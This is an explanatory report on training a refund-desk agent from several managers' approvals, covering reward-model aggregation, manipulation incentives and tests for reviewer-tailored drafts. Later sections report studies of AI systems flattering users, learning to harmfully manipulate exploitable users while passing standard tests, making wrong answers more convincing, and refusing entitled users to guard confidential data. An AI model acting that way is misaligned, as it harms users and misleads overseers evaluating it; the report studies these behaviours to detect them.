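|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ordinary single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean (μ, σ version) | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | 1st percentile (μ, σ version) | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Mean (categorical version) | 32.1% | 66.2% |
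| Both | 1st percentile (categorical version) | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores helped only when the researchers used its lower end. When they ranked answers by mean score, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. When they used the 1st percentile instead, the categorical model preferred harmful answers about half as often as the ordinary model, but lost two points of accuracy. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

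For the heater apology, using the 1st percentile would give the legal manager almost a veto, because an objection would lower that score even if the draft's average score were high. The same caution would be unhelpful for the coat, where it would penalize any reply that a minority of managers disliked.

Later studies found the method harder to use. Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-standard-deviation version and developed two alternatives. The first, a revision of that version, learned how strongly people preferred an answer and which pairs they considered tied. The second, a classifier, predicted how many people would give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

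| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Original μ, σ version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised μ, σ version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original version was better than chance at finding disputes but much worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The revised version avoided that drop in accuracy. Even at the best AUROC, 0.648, the model would rank a pair people agreed on as more disputed than one they disagreed on about a third of the time.

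Fang and colleagues identify a mathematical reason for some of the trouble. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. In their tests, the ordinary mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. They address this by adding two absolute labels per output, which together sort outputs into roughly bad, normal and good. After training on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the extra labels came from other AI models, so the gain may partly reflect what those models had already learned.

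A refund desk already has one absolute label for each draft, the manager's verdict. Letting managers also mark a draft as excellent would add a second. Engineers would still have to allow for how strict each manager is, since A may rate a draft "excellent" that C would rate only "acceptable".

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns random noise into a plausible score for an answer, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Running the model 32 times per answer shows how its scores are distributed. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high helpfulness ratings, a pattern that a single bell curve describes poorly. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of those answers, but also for 37.6% of the answers that people had rated within a point of each other, so clusters are only weak evidence of a real dispute.

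Wang and colleagues also tried two ways of using the predicted spread. Subtracting some of it from each answer's score improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points. On one benchmark, leaving the 30% most uncertain cases undecided raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. For the refund desk, this suggests that a predicted spread is more useful for choosing which drafts a human should see than for adjusting the agent's reward.

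### Which fairness requirements fail

Social choice theorists study how groups combine their members' preferences, and they judge voting rules by requirements called axioms. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes several axioms that standard reward learning violates, along with possible remedies.

One requirement is that near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the result. Suppose the agent writes four near-copies of the refund letter, one offer of store credit and one refusal. Refusals now make up a sixth of the drafts, which is below the 20% threshold, so the refund overtakes store credit. Language models produce near-copies all the time. The proposed remedy gives less weight to drafts that closely resemble others. Engineers must then decide how similar two drafts must be to count as near-copies, and software may rate two refund letters as nearly identical when they differ only in the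 amount.

Another requirement is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred output should get the higher score. Borda count satisfies this, but a reward model with limited ways of describing outputs may not. Suppose a model uses only a draft's length. Every manager prefers a complete 300-word letter to a 10-word note, and the note to a letter that breaks off after 60 words. The model learns that longer is better, because that fits two of the three comparisons and those involve the largest differences in length. It therefore scores the broken-off letter above the note, even though every manager prefers the note. Real reward models use far more than length, and the theorem behind this result proves only that such cases exist. Halpern and colleagues describe the theorem for models that add a simple scoring layer to fixed features, and cite later work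 that extends it to richer models.

Standard reward learning can also fail to give the highest score to an output that a majority prefers to each alternative, as it did with the refund. Sometimes no such output exists. If one manager ranks the outputs refund, credit, refusal from best to worst, a second ranks them credit, refusal, refund, and a third ranks them refusal, refund, credit, then two of the three prefer the refund to the credit, two prefer the credit to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to the refund, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

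Nash learning from human feedback is one remedy that doesn't use scores. It trains the agent to produce outputs that people would prefer to any other agent's at least half the time, on average. The agent would always give the refund in the example with five managers, and would choose each reply a third of the time for the three who disagree in a circle.

In theory, Nash learning loses less average benefit in the worst case than standard reward learning. Let η measure how closely people's choices follow their own interests. When η is large, the best possible average benefit can be at least about η times what standard reward learning achieves. For Nash learning, the worst-case ratio is about η/2, and no method that gets one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee better. The usual loss could be far smaller for both. But Nash learning can choose at random, which would be strange at a refund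 desk because two customers with identical late coat returns could get different answers.

The survey's other remedy is to collect more than one comparison from each person. With only one each, managers who are all indifferent between two replies look the same as managers with strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist and how common each is. Engineers can then choose whether to maximize the average benefit or protect the people who would lose most. They need to know which comparisons came from the same manager, so the approval record has to include each manager's name or a code.

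## Learning and weighing each approver's preferences separately

If the approval record identifies each manager by name or code, engineers can estimate what each one wants instead of fitting one set of scores to everybody. The company then has to decide how much weight to give each manager's preferences.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how pooling preferences can lose information. Half of a group scores three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every option wins half the time, so a single reward model can't distinguish them and may favor one that half the group scores at 0. If engineers keep the two halves separate, they can see that everyone scores the middle option at ½.

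### Predicting each approver's verdicts

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *You Are What You Annotate* that telling a model who was judging, by adding the person's ID to the text, made its predictions worse. They gathered eight datasets in which people had disagreed about things like emotions, humor and hate speech, and trained models to predict each person's answers. On the emotion dataset, one model was right 63.0% of the time with only the text and 60.9% with the annotator's ID added.

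Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learns and combines with the text, worked better. Deng and colleagues tried learning an embedding for each annotator and, separately, averaging the labels the annotator had given elsewhere. On the emotion dataset, the learned embeddings raised the same model's accuracy to 70.0%, and the averaged ones to 68.5%. The gains were between 4% and 17% on four datasets, all with more than 50 annotators. The average annotator had labeled about 2,400 examples in one of these datasets but only 24 in another, so the method doesn't always need thousands of verdicts from each manager.

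Everyone in the test data had also been in the training data, so the experiments didn't test how the model handles a new manager. The model has no learned embedding for someone who has never given a verdict. Engineers could calculate the averaged embedding after a newcomer's first few verdicts, but if the only labels are "approve" and "reject", it depends only on the newcomer's approval rate, so it could indicate that they are strict but not what they are strict about.

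In another design, which Deng and colleagues attribute to Davani and others, a shared part of the model processes the text and each annotator has separate final layers. A new manager would need new layers and enough verdicts to train them. Separate layers also don't remove the need for overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward model with separate scoring parts did little better than guessing on combinations missing from its training data. Predictions of C's verdicts on damaged parcels would be just as unreliable if C never reviewed any.

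Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyze a reward model that needs less data from each person. It describes every reply by a short list of features and gives each manager a set of weights:

manager's score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The model learns the features from everyone's comparisons, so one manager's comparisons only have to determine that manager's weights. When a new manager joins, engineers could keep the features and estimate a few new weights. The mathematical guarantees require the people in the training data to have varied enough preferences. If no existing manager cared about legal risk, the features might not include it, and the model then couldn't represent the preferences of the first legal manager to join.

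### Grouping similar approvers

A company with hundreds of approvers could train one reward model for each group of people who judge alike. To find the groups, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on the people assigned to it. A new approver joins the group whose model best predicts their choices, and needs to make only enough comparisons to tell the groups apart.

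In their test, the method correctly sorted 60 users with two sets of preferences after four rounds. But GPT-4 played all the users from written descriptions of their preferences, and real managers probably wouldn't divide so neatly. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used a dataset of Reddit summaries that identifies the workers who compared them, and found that separate reward models for groups of workers improved the models' win rate.

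A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences can predict a small group's choices poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one model on two groups and changed the groups' relative sizes. With equal groups, the model predicted the first group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the second's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on approvals from one legal manager and ten customer care managers could mispredict the legal manager's choices in the same way.

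Park and colleagues show that using more groups lets each model fit its members better but leaves it fewer comparisons to learn from. The refund desk has only three managers, so it has little reason to group them.

### Four ways to choose a reply

Halpern and colleagues point out that treating reward learning as statistical estimation hides the choice of how to combine people's preferences. With a separate score for each approver's preferences, the company has to make that choice openly.

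Take the customer whose heater scorched the carpet. Suppose the agent has drafted three replies. The "apology" gives a refund and blames "our faulty product". The "refund" returns the money without admitting fault. The "inspection" pays nothing until someone has examined the heater. The managers' estimated scores, out of 10, are:

| Reply | A (customer care) | B | C (legal) | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
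|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 1 | 90 |
| Refund | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 3 | **168** |
| Inspection | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | **4** | 80 |

A weighted sum multiplies each manager's score by a weight and adds the results. In the version *MPO* (2025) describes, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. With equal weights, the agent sends the apology, because A and B like it enough to outweigh C's objection.

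MaxMin-RLHF instead tries to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In this table, that rule selects the inspection. Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to each group's average over all requests, so a group can lose on one reply and gain on others. In one of their tests, the resulting model beat the original model's answers 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one mixture of the two groups' preferences scored 55.1% and 45.1%. With only 50 test prompts, the 15-point gain for the smaller group is about seven or eight answers.

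This rule gives the most influence to whoever is hardest to please, even if that person is wrong. If C forgets the December rule and so scores a refund for the kettle at zero, the agent will still try to satisfy C.

Nash welfare multiplies the managers' scores for each option and selects the one with the highest product, which here is the refund. A very low score from one manager greatly lowers an option's product, though high scores from the others can still make up for it.

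Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that ranges from the average to the lowest score:

combined score = (1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × score))

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as α becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest score. The choice of α can therefore change what the customer receives. For the heater, the apology scores highest under the average, the refund at α = −0.5, and the inspection at α = −1.

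Under authority by subject, each approver decides the questions in their own subject, and scores aren't combined. C decides whether each reply is legally safe and rules out the apology. C also gives the refund a low score, but this doesn't count because C's only objection is that it seems too generous, which isn't a legal concern. A then decides which of the two remaining replies is better customer care and chooses the refund.

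Nash welfare selects the same reply, but a change in one score could alter that. If C disliked the refund's generosity more and scored the refund 1 instead of 3, the product of the refund's scores would fall to 56. Nash welfare would then select the apology, which C considers legally unsafe. Authority by subject would still select the refund, so it is the better rule for questions with a clear owner. It requires separate verdicts on legal safety and customer care, and someone has to decide which approver owns which questions.

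### Whether the scores are comparable

The sum, the lowest score and the product all assume that a 5 from C means the same as a 5 from A. Comparisons between replies can't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores.

The size of the differences between scores isn't a reliable measure of how much a manager cares, either. A manager who chooses less consistently will have a smaller gap between the scores of two replies, but may care just as much and be more distracted.

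The next table shows which reply wins if C's scores for the heater are on a different scale.

| C's scores | Highest sum | Highest lowest score | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Apology | Inspection | Refund |
| Multiplied by three | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Increased by five | Apology | Refund | Apology |

In a weighted sum, tripling C's scores has the same effect as tripling C's weight, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the approvers' scores are multiplied together instead, tripling C's scores doesn't change how the options rank, but adding a constant to them can.

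Park and colleagues mention a version of Nash's rule that avoids both problems by subtracting each person's lowest score before multiplying. It selects the refund in all three rows, but its choice depends on which other replies are on the list. If the agent added a reply that C hated, C's lowest score would fall, and the apology could win even though nobody had changed their mind. Engineers could also rescale every manager's scores to have the same average and spread, but that assumes everyone has equally strong preferences. Asking managers to estimate what a bad reply would cost the company would at least put their judgments in a common unit, dollars.

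### The incentive to exaggerate

Managers who know how the company combines their preferences may have a reason to misreport them. Researchers study this with the assistance game, a model in which a robot helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. The two share a goal, so the person has every reason to be honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximize their total benefit. Each person can then gain by getting the robot to favor their own wishes.

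For example, suppose the agent copies the average goodwill payment that its managers demonstrate. A demonstrates $60, B demonstrates $50, and C thinks $40 is right. If C honestly demonstrates $40, the agent pays $50. If C demonstrates $10, the agent pays $40, which is what C wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show that for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration.

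Verdicts create the same incentive. Suppose the company lets the agent send a kind of reply without review once the managers' average approval rate reaches 60%. On late returns, A approves 90%, B 70% and C 50%, for an average of 70%. C wants to keep checking these replies, so C starts rejecting all of them, including the half C thinks are fine. The average falls to 53%, and the reviews continue. If A and B respond by approving everything, the average rises to 67%, which is enough to end the reviews, but none of the three managers is judging the drafts any more.

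There seems to be no study of managers doing this. Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours it was making racist comments because pranksters had taught it to. Managers have more to lose than pranksters, and many won't know how engineers use their verdicts.

Approvers also have more reason to be honest when their verdicts affect them directly. If C rejects a good draft, C may have to write a replacement while the customer waits. Fickinger and colleagues studied a vote among three people with three options. Misreporting could benefit people with a third of the possible preferences when they cared only about the group's result, but only a ninth when they cared equally about the direct consequences of their own choice. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020),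 adds that these direct consequences matter less the more often the robot acts afterward. That is a concern at a refund desk, where a verdict on one customer's reply may influence thousands of later replies.

### The cost of preventing manipulation

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a learning method strategyproof if no one can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes total benefit is strategyproof.

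Their example for total benefit also works for the refund desk. D cares only about brevity and E only about warmth. Reply 1 scores ½ for both qualities, while reply 2 scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both managers are honest, reply 1 wins with a total of 1 to ¾. But if D pretends to dislike warmth as much as D likes brevity, D's reported score for reply 1 drops to zero, and reply 2 wins by ¾ to ½. D's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and E's falls from ½ to zero.

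The main result is that completely preventing people from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce the total benefit. In the worst case, a method that does this (a "strategyproof" method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of people, or at most a fifth with five managers.

The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Roughly, if three or more options can win, the only voting rule that no one can manipulate is to follow one particular person. An agent that always follows C will send a reply that C scores at 1 and the other four managers score at 0, even if all five score another reply just below 1. The total is then 1 when it could have been nearly 5. Managers who mostly agree would lose much less.

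Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates the weight each manager gives to each feature of a reply, then uses the median weight for each feature. If three managers give brevity weights of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and it would still be 5 if the third manager claimed a weight of 100. Because the method estimates these weights from comparisons, managers still have a small incentive to misreport, which roughly halves each time the number of comparisons they make quadruples.

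The refund desk would have trouble meeting the method's conditions. The agent must be able to change each feature of a reply without affecting the others, but a reply that admits fault is often warmer too. Each manager's comparisons must cover the full range of replies the agent might learn to write, which is a demanding form of overlap. The guarantee that the median comes close to the best average also depends on having many managers, and the desk has only three.

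Park and colleagues attach costs to feedback so that people's best strategy is to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that such financial incentives are often impractical.

### Conflicting instructions at work

A company may also want its agent to follow instructions from several people as it works. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested how 26 language models handle this in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a CEO tells the assistant to stop developing a new model, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Each person has a level of authority, and the assistant is supposed to follow the person with more authority when instructions conflict.

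Nearly all the models did worse when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out the instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 86% and 62%. The disagreement may not explain the whole drop. When Yang and colleagues gave four models only the requests from the users with the most authority, two improved, one hardly changed and one got worse.

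Giving the models a list of everyone's roles and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, didn't reliably help. One of the four models improved by 7.3 percentage points, another got worse by 5.8, and the changes for the other two were too small to be conclusive. A company that adds such a list to its agent's instructions should therefore test whether the agent follows it.

When authority depends on the subject, the agent must also look past job titles, because a junior lawyer may need to overrule a senior manager on a legal question. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by giving the most authority to the person with the most junior title and stating that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%.

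In another scenario, a list specified who could see confidential information, regardless of rank. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1 on the same measures. A refund agent could similarly ignore the legal manager or refuse ordinary requests in case they raise a legal issue.

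The people and workplaces were invented, and the researchers didn't train the models on anyone's approvals. They also warn against treating their ranking as a recommendation. They say that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can check, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### Pleasing each manager separately

An agent that has learned each manager's preferences could write whatever the next reviewer likes. Manager D approves 90% of brief replies, and manager E approves 80% of detailed ones. If each reviews half the drafts and the agent tailors each draft to its reviewer, 85% will pass. If the agent used one style for everyone, at most 70% would pass.

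The tailored agent has the higher approval rate, but it hasn't learned an organizational standard. Two customers with the same problem would get different replies because different managers were on duty. If brief replies suit customers on chat, the company can make them a rule for chat, which will still apply when D and E swap teams.

Combining the managers' scores would at least give both customers the same kind of reply. But if the scores were weighted equally, that kind of reply could change whenever a manager joined or left, even if the company's policy stayed the same.

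## Testing whether an agent has learned a shared standard

An approval rate alone can't show whether an agent has learned a shared standard, because the agent can also raise it by tailoring each draft to its reviewer. To find out, the company has to change who reviews the drafts, or what the agent knows about the reviewer, and see whether the drafts and verdicts change.

### What each explanation predicts

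If the agent has learned an organizational standard, a manager whose verdicts were not in the training data should approve its drafts about as often as the other managers do, after allowing for how strict each manager is. The agent should also write similar replies if engineers retrain it on verdicts collected under a different assignment. An agent that has learned an artifact of the assignment should fail at least one of these checks.

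Which one it fails depends on how the artifact works. The agent may have averaged the managers, so that it writes briefly for everyone because D did most of the reviews. Or it may tailor each draft to the manager it expects. Suppose D and E each review half the drafts, and the company secretly swaps their queues after the agent has finished writing. D approves 90% of brief replies and 60% of detailed ones, and E approves 30% and 80%, so the results would be:

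| Agent | Approved by the expected managers | Approved after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tailors each draft | 85% | 45% |
| Always writes detailed replies | 70% | 70% |
| Always writes brief replies | 60% | 60% |

The swap exposes tailoring immediately, but it can't show whether an agent always writes brief replies because of company policy or because of D's working hours. Engineers have to change the training data to find that out.

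### Geva's experiments on annotators

Most of these tests have a precedent in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three datasets of language questions in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. A model trained on such data might learn the writers' habits instead of the task.

The researchers first included the writer's identity with each example they gave to BERT, a small language model. Its accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

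| Dataset | Without the writer's ID | With the writer's ID |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9% | 84.5% |

They then had BERT predict who wrote each example from the example alone, choosing between the five most productive writers and "other". They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that writer that are right. A perfect score is 1. BERT recognized the top five CommonsenseQA writers easily, scoring 0.76 to 0.91, but scored below 0.5 on MNLI's writers.

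Geva and colleagues tested BERT on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data. For groups of five less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in about half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

A new writer's questions might just be harder, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set, removing others to keep its size the same. If difficulty were the problem, seeing a few of the questions shouldn't help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT hadn't seen enough of their habits. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, so difficulty was the more likely explanation there. A refund desk would need the same check if C gets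 the hardest drafts.

These annotators wrote the examples, though, while managers judge drafts that an agent wrote. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied people who rated text. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Adding a person's ID to the text had made predictions worse in some earlier experiments, but here it helped considerably when the training data included other ratings by that person. For people not in the training data, neither an ID nor their age, gender, race and education meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

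Those personal details had helped with familiar raters, but mainly those whose combination of details was unique. The model was using the combination to identify the rater. A company that deletes C's name from the approval record but keeps "legal, part-time, joined in March" may still reveal who C is.

An improvement from adding identity shows only that people judge in consistently different ways, not that an agent trained on their verdicts has picked up any one person's habits.

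### Holding out an approver

In a hold-out test, engineers train a reward model only on the verdicts of managers A and B, then measure how well it predicts manager C's. They repeat this with A and then B held out.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a version of this test that OpenAI ran for InstructGPT. OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers they had trained on. Since labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, the models predicted the held-out group's choices almost as well as could be expected. But OpenAI had screened its labelers and given them the same detailed instructions, and a group's average can hide one person whose choices differ from the rest. A company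 training an agent on three managers' approvals would have to check the results for each manager separately.

A held-out manager's verdicts can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the agent's standard, such as the manager's own inconsistency. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in one dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, compared with about a third in another dataset. If the manager changes their verdict on 20% of drafts they see twice, and is equally unsure about every draft, even a perfect model would correctly predict only 89% of their verdicts.

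The test can also overestimate a model's performance. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) notes that when many people judge many of the same items, a random split puts the same people and items in both the training and test sets. Removing both kinds of overlap can mean discarding much of the data. At the refund desk, training a model on A's verdict on a draft would help it predict C's verdict on that draft, so engineers should hold out the drafts as well as the manager.

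Leaving out one manager of three also makes the training data much less varied. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives a bound on a reward model's error that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. A poor result might therefore mean that two managers are too few to learn from, which would be a reason to recruit more approvers rather than blame the assignment.

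When the company tests the agent itself, it should compare the gains in managers' approval rates instead of the final rates. Suppose the engineers trained the agent on none of C's verdicts, and C approved 40% of comparable drafts before training and 60% afterward. That increase is good evidence that the agent learned something C also values, even if A now approves 95%. This test still wouldn't reveal a mistake that A, B and C all make.

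### Reassigning the verdicts

Engineers can test the effect of the assignment more directly if two managers have reviewed the same drafts. They build two training records from those drafts, one with A's verdicts on damaged parcels and C's on late returns, and the other with the reverse. They then train an agent on each record and give both agents the same new requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with reward models followed similar logic, but this test would use verdicts from the company's own managers.

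Two training runs on identical data can also produce different agents, because training involves random choices. Orlikowski and colleagues ran each main setting 30 times for this reason. Suppose agents trained on the same record offer different refunds on 5% of requests. If agents trained on the two different records differ on 20%, most of that difference probably comes from the assignment. If they also differ on 5%, the assignment has had no visible effect.

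If no cases were reviewed by more than one manager, engineers can give some managers' verdicts more weight, retrain the agent, and check whether its replies change. Unchanged replies can be falsely reassuring if the managers reviewed different kinds of cases. For example, the agent's replies about parcels might stay the same only because manager C never reviewed any.

### Sending finished drafts to random approvers

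The company can also run a test without changing the training data, by choosing a reviewer at random after the agent has written each draft. The agent still expects the usual reviewer. The company can then compare how often a manager approves drafts written for that manager and drafts written for others. This comparison is useful because the same manager's severity affects both rates. If the agent tailors its drafts to the expected reviewer, D would approve 90% of the drafts written for D but only 60% of those written for E.

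The requests have to be comparable too. If D normally handles chat and E handles letters, D might reject drafts meant for E because D doesn't know the rules for letters. A better test would compare requests that could have gone to either manager. Small effects also take a lot of reviewing to detect reliably. A fall from 70% to 66% would require roughly 2,000 drafts in each group, whereas a few dozen would be enough for a fall from 85% to 45%.

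### Models that adjust to the person judging

Tailoring is a realistic concern because language models already adjust to people. One form of this is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Recent evidence suggests that training with human preferences, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, is only part of the cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community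 Alignment. How much a dataset rewards flattery therefore seems to depend on who judges the answers and what researchers ask them to do.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The refund desk should therefore test its agent both before and after training it on approvals. If the agent already changed its drafts to suit a named manager before that training, the approvals didn't create the habit.

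These studies mostly concern judges the model couldn't identify during training. A model that can recognize its judges can win more approval by treating them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated users' approval. In one experiment, 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, and the prompt gave some background about each user. The model learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest, even when the prompt didn't describe them as gullible.

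This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved models' scores in these experiments but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that the behavior can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

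Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can only learn what works on average. But a refund agent might see the manager's name or infer it from the queue. If the agent treated one manager differently and that manager reviewed 2% of drafts, a random sample of 50 drafts would have a 36% chance of including none of that manager's drafts. The company should therefore check a separate sample for each manager.

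### Changing only the stated reviewer

Engineers can check whether the agent tailors its replies to the reviewer, without using managers' time, by giving it the same request and changing only the reviewer's name. They generate several replies for each name and compare the refund, the reasons and the tone.

Some differences between drafts for different managers may be legitimate. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps a demographic attribute in a prompt and uses separate grading rules for cases where the answer should stay the same and cases where it should change. Where it should change, an answer gets a high mark for using the attribute only if the grader can name the specific claim or recommendation that improved the answer. A draft for the legal manager might reasonably include more evidence about the heater, but the customer's refund shouldn't depend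 on which manager is on duty.

Graders should judge how much two replies differ without guessing why. The procedure in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) removes signs of the user's identity or wishes from a conversation, generates a new reply, and has a grader judge only how much it differs from the original. A reply can give good reasons and still have moved toward what the user wanted, so only a pattern across many comparisons indicates that the user's identity caused the change.

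The agent may also give different replies because it has no firm answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which models change their answers does not separate how hard someone pushes them from how firmly they held the original answer. If the agent alternates between a refund and store credit for the late coat even when the reviewer stays the same, a change between D and E may have nothing to do with the reviewer. Engineers should generate several replies under the same name to measure this variation.

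They should also compare one manager's profile with another's, rather than with a prompt that has no profile, because an agent might react to any personal profile without having learned anything about D. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile just before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Inappropriate agreement also rose after a conversation full of someone else's personal details, but fell slightly after a long neutral text.

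Changing the name won't reveal averaging, because an agent that writes briefly for everyone will do so under either name. It may also miss tailoring if the agent recognizes D by the chat queue rather than the name.

### Predicting the approver from the draft

Engineers can also adapt Geva's test of recognizing writers by training a classifier to guess from a finished draft which manager the agent expected to review it. If managers receive requests at random and the classifier still does better than chance on new drafts, the agent is probably writing differently for different managers.

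When C reviews all the late returns, however, the classifier can identify C just by detecting that a draft is about a late return. Engineers therefore need a second classifier that is given only the customer's request. If it identifies the manager 80% of the time and adding the draft doesn't improve on that, the draft contains no visible sign of tailoring. If adding the draft raises accuracy to 95%, engineers should check which features of the draft identify the manager. These could be harmless, such as the manager's name in the signature. Failing to identify the manager isn't conclusive either, because the classifier may be too weak or have too few examples.

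Written reasons also provide evidence. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes habits in annotators' explanations, including their length and their use of negation and quotation. If the agent learns from managers' reasons, engineers could check whether C's favorite phrases have started appearing in its drafts for everyone.

The company could also check which qualities each manager tends to approve. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) describes a method for finding such qualities automatically. Using it, Movva et al. found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets dislike them. Learning separate weights for individual annotators also improved predictions. A list of the qualities each manager favors would help the company spot a preference that its policy doesn't mention, but someone would still have to check whether the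 trained agent had acquired that preference.

### When approvers adopt the agent's habits

The tests so far assume that the managers' standards don't depend on the agent. But managers read its drafts every day and may come to see its habits as normal. If they do, they approve more of its drafts, and training on those approvals strengthens the habits in the next version of the agent.

Training can raise approval without improving the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing, raising approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness.

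Suggestions can also change people's judgments. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to choose labels for the themes in conversations about health and vaccines. Five workers labeled each quote. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of them also chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% when workers could see GPT-4's labels. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

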